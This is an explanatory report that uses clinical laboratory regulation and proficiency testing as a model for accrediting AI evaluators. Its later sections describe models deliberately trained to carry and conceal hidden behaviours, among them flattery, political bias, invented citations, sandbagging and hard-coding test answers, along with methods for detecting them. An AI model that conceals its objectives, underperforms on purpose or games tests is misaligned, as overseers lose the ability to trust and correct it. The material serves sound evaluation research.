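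| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked results | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
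| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor largely accepts what the company says about the model and how it was built. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one the company has released.

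Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 feasible at the time. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Unlike CLIA's categories, the levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how hard the work is. Brundage and colleagues do not settle which systems need which level, but they suggest higher levels where the risks are more worrying or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

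AAL-4's protection against deception mainly concerns deception by the company. An honest company could give auditors everything they ask for and still have a model with deceptive tendencies that nobody knows how to detect. More access would help the auditors search for those tendencies, but it would not show whether the auditors can recognise them.

### Scoring two AI evaluations

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a scripted multiple-choice test. Software presents the questions and compares the answers with a key. Staff need little specialised knowledge or training, the questions come ready-made, and interpretation is minimal. The test might get 2 points for troubleshooting, because someone must decide what to do with answers in the wrong format, and 1 on each of the other criteria. Its total of 8 would put it in the moderate category.

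An open-ended search for deception, by contrast, requires specialised knowledge and experience. The evaluator builds the situations by hand, investigates odd results and uses judgement to interpret long transcripts. Suitable control materials are scarce. The search might score 3 points on six criteria and 2 on operational steps, since software can repeat the runs, for a total of 20 out of 21.

This ranking is sensible, but the scores are misleading in several situations. The first is when an important decision depends on an easy test. For example, a developer might use multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. The test would still get 8 points, even though a falsely reassuring result could do far more harm than an error in a search for minor dishonesty.

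The difficulty of a test can also depend on the model being tested. A potassium measurement is about equally difficult for most patients' blood, but even a simple multiple-choice test becomes hard to interpret if an AI model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A complexity score assigned to a test for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and complexity scores would need to expire in a similar way.

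Automation could also lower a test's complexity score without making a model's deception any easier to find. A company might package ready-made scenarios with an AI judge and sell them as a product that anyone can run. The scores for knowledge, training, materials and interpretation could then each fall from 3 to 1, which would lower the total from 20 to 12, just low enough for moderate complexity. Medical tests become simpler in the same way, but the FDA reviews evidence about a test before it grants a waiver. Without a similar review of the AI judge, automation would only move the difficult judgement into the product, where users can't see it.

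CLIA's scoring also gives too little weight to missing controls. A test with no control material gets at most two more points than one with excellent controls. In a search for deception, having no control may mean nobody can tell whether the method works. Missing controls deserve a separate rule, such as requiring the evaluator to state in the report that no one has tested the method on a model known to deceive.

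A tiering scheme for AI evaluators should therefore record a test's difficulty separately from the consequences of a wrong answer. Difficulty could determine who may do the work, as it does for laboratories, and the consequences could determine how much access and outside checking the evaluation needs. The multiple-choice test on dangerous biology would then need few specialists to run it, but its result would need close scrutiny. Evaluators who do only easy, low-stakes work could have lighter duties, but inspectors should still visit a random sample of them, because the surveys of waived sites found problems that were not apparent from the certificates alone.

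## A correct measurement and a meaningful one

CLIA's complexity categories determine who may run a test, but they don't show that the result means anything for the patient. Analytical validity is how accurately and repeatably a test measures what it claims to measure. Clinical validity is how well the result identifies or predicts the patient's condition. Clinical utility is whether having the result benefits the patient. A genetic test from around 1990 had analytical validity but little clinical validity or utility.

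### A carrier test for cystic fibrosis

A child develops cystic fibrosis after inheriting a defective copy of one gene from each parent. People with a single defective copy are healthy carriers. In 1989 researchers located the gene and a common mutation in it, ΔF508, so laboratories could test anyone for it, even without a family history. *Framing utility* (Sturdy, 2022) describes the debate that followed among American geneticists.

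Suppose a laboratory detected ΔF508 correctly in every sample, so that its analytical validity was perfect. Only about 70 per cent of carriers had this mutation, and nobody had yet identified the other mutations. The laboratory would correctly tell the remaining 30 per cent of carriers that they did not have ΔF508, and many would conclude that they weren't carriers. If both partners in a couple were carriers, the chance of detecting both was 0.7 × 0.7, or about half.

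The clinical utility was also doubtful. In about one American couple in 15, one partner would test positive and the other negative. These couples, whose position one journalist called "genetic limbo", would learn that their risk of having an affected child was about 1 in 500. Two carriers have a 1-in-4 chance with each pregnancy, so the figure implies that the partner who tested negative still had about a 1-in-125 chance of being a carrier. It was hard to know what to do with the results, and there were too few genetic counsellors to explain them.

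By 1992 the test could detect almost 90 per cent of carriers, and therefore both partners in about 80 per cent of at-risk couples. The American Society of Human Genetics still advised against testing people with no family history until pilot studies were complete. The test's improved clinical validity did not show whether mass screening would do more good than harm.

### Who checks what

CLIA focuses on analytical validity. *The Legal Past, Present and Future of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (Pergament and Ilijic, 2014) explains that a laboratory running an unmodified FDA-cleared test must show that it can match the manufacturer's performance. If the laboratory modifies the test, it must establish its own figures for accuracy, precision and the smallest amount the test can detect. CMS's *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) says that CLIA "does not address the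 clinical validity of any test".

The FDA considers clinical validity when it reviews tests that manufacturers sell to laboratories. Utility is largely left to physicians, who decide when to order a test, and to insurers, who decide whether to pay for it.

Even the analytical checks on genetic tests had a gap. Pergament and Ilijic report that CLIA specified no proficiency testing for these tests, because genetics was not a designated specialty and none of the regulated analytes was DNA or RNA. CMS considered adding a genetics specialty but decided against it, partly because many tests might have too few samples for proficiency testing and partly because data were too scarce to assess clinical validity.

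### Why most positive results can be wrong

Clinical validity also depends on how common the condition is. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose both are 99 per cent, the condition affects 1 person in 1,000, and 100,000 people take the test.

| Result | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
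|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Negative | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 positive results are right, or about 9 per cent. This proportion is the positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of people with the condition, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

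If a specialist clinic gives the same test to a group of patients in which 1 in 10 has the condition, about 92 per cent of positive results are right. The laboratory does the same work in both cases.

Proficiency testing is very unlikely to catch this. With five samples and a pass mark of 80 per cent, a laboratory fails only if it gets at least two wrong. A laboratory that errs on 1 per cent of samples will fail about one round in 1,000. Some false positives aren't laboratory errors. If a few healthy people have the substance the test detects, the laboratory is right to report it, and the mistake is to treat the substance as proof of disease. A laboratory can therefore pass every proficiency test even if most of its positive results mislead physicians.

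Physicians can reduce the problem by testing people at higher risk or by confirming positive results. In the original example, a second positive result from an equally accurate test would raise the predictive value from 9 to about 91 per cent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. A second test using the same method might make the same error again.

### The dispute over laboratory-developed tests

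A laboratory may also design a test for its own use, called a laboratory-developed test (LDT). For decades the FDA claimed authority over LDTs but generally did not enforce its requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) stated that most LDTs would not need FDA approval before use. A laboratory could therefore offer a new test once it had shown the test's analytical validity, even if no federal agency had reviewed its clinical validity.

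In *Americans Deserve Accurate and Reliable Diagnostic Tests, Wherever They Are Made*, Shuren and Hughes (2024) argued on behalf of the FDA and CMS for ending this policy. When the policy began, they wrote, LDTs were mostly simple tests that laboratories made in small numbers for local patients. Since then, the FDA had learned of tests that could have led to the wrong treatment for heart disease or cancer, or to incorrect diagnoses of autism and Alzheimer's disease. They also thought it unfair that manufacturers faced a review that laboratories did not. Some people had suggested expanding CLIA instead, but Shuren and Hughes replied that CMS lacked the expertise to determine whether tests work.

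Laboratories had already objected on legal grounds. In a 2013 petition, according to Pergament and Ilijic, the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA) argued that LDTs are proprietary procedures, not medical devices, and are not distributed commercially. ACLA (2024) also raised practical objections in response to questions from Senator Bill Cassidy. It said that LDTs had driven medical innovation at an extraordinary pace, and asked that laboratories be free to make minor improvements without another review. AACC (2021), a professional society for laboratory medicine, acknowledged that CLIA doesn't require clinical validity but pointed to the private accreditors that many of these laboratories use.

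The FDA's final rule, issued on 6 May 2024, added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. ACLA, its member HealthTrackRx and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued (Law, 2025, *FDA scraps 'Final Rule' classifying LDTs as medical devices*). On 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas set the rule aside and returned the matter to the health secretary for further consideration.

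AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the FDA had exceeded its authority and that the agency did not appeal. AABB, a blood-banking association, had opposed the rule as costly and harmful to innovation and patient care. On 19 September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words (Federal Register, 2025) and resumed enforcement discretion.

The court ruled on what the FDA could do under existing law, not on whether LDTs are clinically valid. The FDA's examples show that some LDTs were probably harmful, but not how many. The claims about innovation come from an industry that would have paid for the reviews, but frequent reviews could plausibly discourage small improvements.

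AI evaluators would face a similar question, because many design their own scenarios, rubrics and judge models. A law that creates an accreditation scheme should specify who, if anyone, may review those methods. Otherwise a regulator may spend years preparing a review process that a court then strikes down.

### Whether the score measures the disposition

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of analytical validity is scoring transcripts accurately and consistently. The equivalent of clinical validity is whether the score predicts what the model does after release. Researchers usually call the link between a score and its meaning construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

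Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Laboratories agree on what potassium is, but 47.8 per cent of the articles that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness".

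*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) shows how evaluators can agree on scores without agreeing on what went wrong. The study tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behaviours, with an AI judge scoring each response from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated strongly with the average of five human raters (r = 0.84). But the judge and the raters seldom marked the same specific faults in a response, which a developer needs to know to fix them. Their agreement on faults was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, though this figure may rest on few cases because only eight of the 50 responses were clear failures.

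Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and they interpret this as a general alignment factor. Some of the pattern may arise because a single AI judge scored every scenario.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for that suspicion. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure refusal of harmful requests should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more than with a benchmark for something else. But benchmarks of the same concept often ranked models differently for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, with correlations close to zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. When Desai and colleagues compared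 benchmarks scored by an AI judge with all the rest, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just be reasoning badly.

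Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove a benchmark is bad, because a concept such as bias may include several unrelated tendencies. Their method also confirmed one distinction that designers had intended, since models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at avoiding needless refusals. They tested only single exchanges, so their results provide little evidence about long, open-ended searches for deception.

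*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes those searches. It compares research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and argues that the AI research is repeating some of their methodological errors. It accepts that future models may scheme, but warns that researchers are prone to motivated reasoning on the subject. Agreement between readers does not protect against this if they all share the same preconception.

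### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct test of an evaluation is to compare its findings with the model's later behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind became the forecast for its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the same grader measured the actual rates in real conversations with it.

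When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time for prohibited content such as sexual material. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54 per cent of the time. Predicted and actual rates also correlated strongly (r = 0.91), but some misbehaviours are so much more common than others that even a crude forecast can produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was more accurate when rates changed substantially.

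The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

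As with tests for rare diseases, false positives can outnumber real cases here. At a true rate of 35 in 100,000, a grader that wrongly flagged just 1 clean conversation in 1,000 would produce almost three false alarms for every real case. If it made the same mistake before and after release, the forecast would look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates were both far too high. OpenAI had validated its graders in earlier work, but comparing forecasts with outcomes does not test them again.

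Outside evaluators have less data because developers hold the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. These are among the behaviours that most concern people who commission searches for deception.

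Sheahan and Carroll also compared their results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked 11 models almost identically, even though WildChat consists mainly of short, ordinary conversations. Perhaps everyday faults predict dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that everyday faults largely determine Petri's overall score too, which would make that score weaker evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour than it appears.

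Even an accurate finding about a model may not apply to a product built around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two clinical advice services that use the same model. One service passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two services. The paper also reports an experiment with 180 transcripts, in which a prompt telling models to help users check their answers worked almost perfectly on one model and had no effect on another.

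A similar problem arises in medicine with the factor V Leiden test, which detects a mutation that makes blood clot more easily. After a liver transplant, a laboratory can read the patient's DNA correctly and still mislead the physician, because the new liver produces the clotting factor and the patient's own DNA no longer shows which version is in the blood. *Thrombophilia testing in the inpatient setting* therefore classed the test as inappropriate for these patients.

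### What accreditation would certify

Accreditation like that of clinical laboratories could certify that an AI evaluator follows its written method, scores transcripts consistently and finds planted behaviours at a known rate. If an accredited evaluator reported that a model hid its mistake in 12 of 2,000 runs of a bookkeeping task, accreditation would be a reason to trust that count. It would not justify the claim that the model will seldom deceive its users, which also depends on whether the tasks resemble real use, whether the model behaves the same way outside a test, and whether its dispositions are stable. It also would not show that the developer should release the model.

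The certificate should therefore name the methods and behaviours the evaluator was examined on. Each report should identify the model version, the instructions and tools it had, and the conditions to which the finding applies. If an evaluator wants to claim more, it should publish a forecast before release, and the developer should give it enough data to check the forecast afterwards. An independent reader should also check a sample of the grader's decisions, because the same grading error in both the forecast and the later check could make the forecast look correct.

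Forecasts of this kind can provide evidence about common misbehaviour. They're much less useful for failures so rare or so damaging that nobody can wait to count cases. For those, an evaluator can report how thoroughly it searched and what it has found in models known to have the fault, but even an accredited evaluator cannot predict from a clean result that the failure won't happen.

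## Making test samples whose answers are known

An evaluator that claims to detect deception should be able to find it in a model known to deceive, and someone has to make that model. Proficiency-testing providers similarly have to make blood samples with known answers. But the processing that lets them supply hundreds of laboratories can also make the samples less like patients' blood.

### From donors to vials

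The simple solutions that CAP sent out in 1949 had certain answers but resembled blood very little. Many of today's samples are much closer to patient samples. Sullivan and colleagues describe tissue-typing programmes in which CAP ships plasma, white blood cells and whole blood, and laboratories extract the DNA themselves.

*Experiences and challenges for EQA providers* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) explains that a provider cannot ethically take enough blood from one sick patient to supply several hundred laboratories. (EQA, or external quality assessment, is the usual name for proficiency testing outside the United States.) The provider therefore usually pools serum from several donors. Few donors have the very high or low concentrations that matter most in disease, so the provider often "spikes" the pool by adding the analyte. It then adds stabilisers or freeze-dries the serum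 to make it last.

Test samples can also be made from other materials. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) compared commercial controls, pooled patient serum, purified protein and serum from pigs as possible materials for testing troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks.

After dividing the pool into vials, the provider picks some at random and measures each more than once. Results should vary no more between vials than between repeated readings of the same vial. To check that the samples will stay stable during delivery, the provider can keep some vials warm for as long as delivery might take and then measure them again.

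The last step is to assign the sample a value, ideally by a reference method. Such a method is usually too slow or expensive for routine work, but other substances in the sample have little effect on its results, and it does not depend on the participants' instruments. Many analytes have no reference method. Vierbaum and colleagues report that procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, has neither a reference method nor a primary standard, so a provider can only compare laboratories with one another.

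### When processing changes the result

The matrix is everything in a specimen apart from the analyte, and a matrix effect is a change it causes in the result. Pooling, spiking and preserving serum alter its matrix. Proteins are especially vulnerable because processing can change their structure, whereas a small, simple molecule such as urea is less likely to be affected. Additives can also interfere with the measurement itself, and *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* gives the example of anticoagulants in hormone tests.

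In this invented example, a provider sends out a processed sample of a protein with a reference value of 50 units and accepts results within 10 per cent of that value.

| Specimen | Reference method | Instrument A | Instrument B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Patient 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Patient 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Processed sample | 50 | 50 | 56 |

Instrument B reacts to the preservative and reads the processed sample 12 per cent high, but it reads patients' samples correctly. All the laboratories that use it therefore fail. If they adjust it until it reads the processed sample as 50, a patient whose true value is 50 will get a result of about 45 (50 ÷ 1.12). The same matrix effect can hide a real error. If a badly calibrated Instrument B reads patients' samples 12 per cent low, it will read the processed sample as about 49 (50 × 0.88 × 1.12), and the laboratory will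 pass.

The processed sample in this example lacks commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that a commutable material gives the same response as a routine specimen containing the same amount of analyte. They add that a material can be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another. A real example is the World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus, which can be dangerous to transplant patients. Enough infected patient material is hard to obtain, so manufacturers grow the virus in tissue culture. The standard made this way showed a matrix effect in whole blood, according to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*.

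To test whether a processed sample is commutable, a provider should measure it and at least 30 fresh patient specimens with as many methods as possible. The patients' results show how any two methods normally compare. If the processed sample's results fit that pattern, the sample is commutable for those two methods.

Vierbaum and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test every batch for commutability. Some of them are from INSTAND, a German proficiency testing provider that would have to pay for such studies, but the obstacles they describe are real. Freezing can damage proteins, so all the donors must give blood on the same day, and their results should range from very low to very high. Batches made in the same way can still differ. On one data set, the two standard statistical methods disagreed about whether the materials were commutable.

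Without a commutability study, a provider often cannot tell whether an error comes from the sample or the instrument. For creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work, there is good evidence that one of the methods is at fault. This older chemical method also reacts with glucose and bilirubin, and it was less accurate than enzymatic methods even on samples that researchers had judged commutable. Laboratories that fail with it therefore need a better method.

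### What a good sample requires

Proficiency testing against a known answer therefore requires an agreed definition of the analyte and a way for the provider to establish the answer without relying on participants. The sample must also remain stable, be the same for every participant, and behave like a real specimen.

AI models easily meet the conditions that test samples be stable and identical. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a computer file. A provider can give every evaluator an exact copy and use the same file again in ten years, which is impossible with serum. Evaluators must also run the file the same way, so the provider has to specify the software, instructions and tools.

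Finding an independent answer is harder, because there is no reference method for deception. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, so its experiments used models with deliberately induced faults. Researchers usually call such models "model organisms".

Planting a behaviour resembles spiking serum in that the provider knows what it added but still has to measure the effect. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained a model only on conversations in which it confirmed users' correct answers, then tested whether it would also confirm incorrect ones. Training data alone therefore may not show how strong the resulting behaviour is. If the provider measures that strength with an AI judge, that part of the answer depends on the same kind of tool that the participants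 use.

A provider can measure how much potassium a serum pool contained before spiking, but it cannot measure every disposition a model had before training. An evaluator might therefore correctly report a fault that isn't in the answer key, so the provider would need a way to check such reports before marking them wrong.

### The auditing game and AuditBench

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the automatic scorer used in training and to conceal that objective. They then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. It contrasts this with another 2025 exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Such exercises need skilled people who don't know the answer, so a team cannot repeat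 one after learning what was hidden.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, released in February 2026, so that researchers could repeat similar tests with an AI agent as the investigator. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained versions of it to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations about AI safety.

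Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained them to imitate replies that didn't disclose it. The other, KTO, also used their earlier disclosures as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment produced 56 models.

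The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test and, in most runs, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives the main results.

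| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | The model continues pieces of plain text that the helper writes | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The model writes a user's message in a situation that the helper invents | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The helper chooses the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
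| No extra tool | The investigator only chats | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The investigator must devise the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator can read 50 conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The way the models were trained affected the investigator's success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 22.2 per cent on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with SFT concealment, but lowered it slightly on both groups with KTO concealment.

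Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator then misread. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A proficiency test should therefore grade the evaluator's final report rather than rely only on a tool's success in a separate demonstration.

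AuditBench's success rates would make poor pass marks because a stronger investigator might do better, and an investigator can succeed despite making up to nine wrong guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an evaluator would raise a false alarm about a model without one. A proficiency-testing scheme would also need models without planted behaviours, just as laboratories need negative samples.

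Sheshadri and colleagues also found a manufacturing fault in their first set of models. In about a fifth of 11,060 transcripts, the model under test finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Almost all these transcripts came from KTO-trained models. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in the KTO data had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. After correcting the data, they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. On a set of test prompts, the rate of invented user messages in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. Because copies of a model are identical, every participant in a proficiency testing scheme would have received the same fault.

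### How far this resembles a commutability failure

A commutability failure changes how two methods compare, and AuditBench has clear examples. Text completion with a helper succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models, but on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Evaluators with the text-completion tool would therefore look excellent if a provider sent out only document-trained models, but much like everyone else if it sent out only the hardest models.

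The comparison is weaker for the overall differences in difficulty. KTO training taught the models to conceal their behaviour better, so a lower success rate may mean there was less evidence to find. A laboratory would have similar trouble detecting a very low concentration of a drug. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not ensure that every version of a model showed its behaviour equally often, so some may have been easier to catch because they misbehaved more.

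Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with the second problem by matching the strength of the behaviour across models. They planted three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each habit, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed the habit at similar rates. They then tried to find the habit with several techniques that examine a model's internal activations.

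The results still depended heavily on how Szablewski and colleagues had trained the models. One technique, the activation oracle, uses a second AI model to describe the activations of the first in ordinary language. It identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in new models trained to imitate the originals' replies, even though the new models showed the habit about as often. This is the nearest parallel to instruments that give different readings for the same amount of analyte. The models were very small and their habits were harmless, so the size of the effect may not carry over to deception in a frontier model.

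A commutability study compares processed samples with patients' specimens. These two studies only compare one kind of planted-behaviour model with another, so neither can show whether results on planted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring faults. An evaluator's success rate on natural faults cannot match both 51 and 22 per cent, and it might match neither.

### Whether a disposition is a stable analyte

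A blood sample has one potassium concentration, whoever ordered the test, but a model's disposition is a rate that depends on the situations an evaluator chooses. The models that Szablewski and colleagues trained showed their habits in only 0.14 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts, on average. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat alone. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could ask the model to write users' messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

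Researchers built those conditions into the models, but Transluce found that behaviour that nobody planted also varies with who the user appears to be. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that, for some models, it also varies with the instructions in the prompt. Tools and settings probably matter too, since Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

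Chance also affects the result, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched their transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, an AI rater flagged several besides the invented user messages. They then generated about 17,000 new replies, in which these other behaviours recurred less than 1 per cent of the time. A single alarming transcript is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. A few clean runs are also weak evidence that a model lacks one. If a model deceives in 1 per cent of runs, an evaluator who runs it 50 times will see no deception about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

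Updates can change a disposition completely, as correcting the KTO data did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the model, its software and its users change, though this timescale is their judgement rather than a measurement.

A provider can avoid most of these problems in a test sample by freezing the model and fixing the conditions. The answer key should give a rate with a margin of error, such as "deceives in 30 to 40 per cent of these 200 situations, with this system prompt and these tools". The rate depends on both the model and the situations, so the provider should not expect the same rate from an evaluator that uses its own situations. The provider can still fairly ask whether the evaluator found the behaviour and described it correctly.

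### When participants have seen the sample

Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, training data and agent. This helps other researchers but makes the models unsuitable for a formal examination, because an investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours could choose ten at random and succeed 71 per cent of the time. That is a higher success rate than investigators had with any of the tools.

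Knowing last year's potassium values would help laboratories much less, because the provider can easily change the concentration. To change an AI sample, the provider must train a new behaviour and check its strength. Participants who can keep the weights can also practise on old samples indefinitely.

An evaluator with the weights could also take a shortcut by comparing the sample with the original model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results this way, but many commercial models have no obvious counterpart to compare against. A provider could build its samples on an unpublished model and let evaluators use them only on its own computers. Evaluators that examine activations would then have to examine them through the provider's system.

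### Planted and natural faults

Even an unpublished model may show signs of tampering. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted behaviours. They gave each model and its unaltered original the same 10,000 passages of random text, averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens, and translated the results into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were about cooking, even though the passages were not.

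An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without it did so in 39 per cent, even with ten times as many chances to question the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. An evaluator could therefore do well on models with planted behaviours by detecting the narrow training, but miss a fault that arose during normal development.

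Researchers disagree about how to make more realistic samples. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. In their experiments, mixing removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tried an equal mixture and found no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four. When they instead added the habit to the data for one of the model's original training stages, it was usually among the hardest to find, but this does not show that it resembled a natural habit.

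*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes quality checks a provider could apply to each sample. A planted model should show its planted behaviour when the trigger is present and seldom otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and neither its written reasoning nor its activations should reveal the training. A published set of planted models scored 85.7 per cent of the original's level for conversation but only 46.7 per cent for natural-looking reasoning.

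They also suggest a remedy that resembles dilution, which averages the weights of the planted and original models:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × planted weights

In a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias stayed about as strong when *q* was reduced from 1 to 0.8, but became too weak to use at 0.6 or below. As *q* fell, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning moved back towards the original model's.

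These checks help reject damaged samples, but they measure how closely a sample resembles the original model, not how closely it resembles a model with a natural fault. They were also inconsistently related to detection. Models with a racial bias tended to show more visible evidence of it when their medical accuracy was higher, while models with a gender bias tended to show less when they conversed better.

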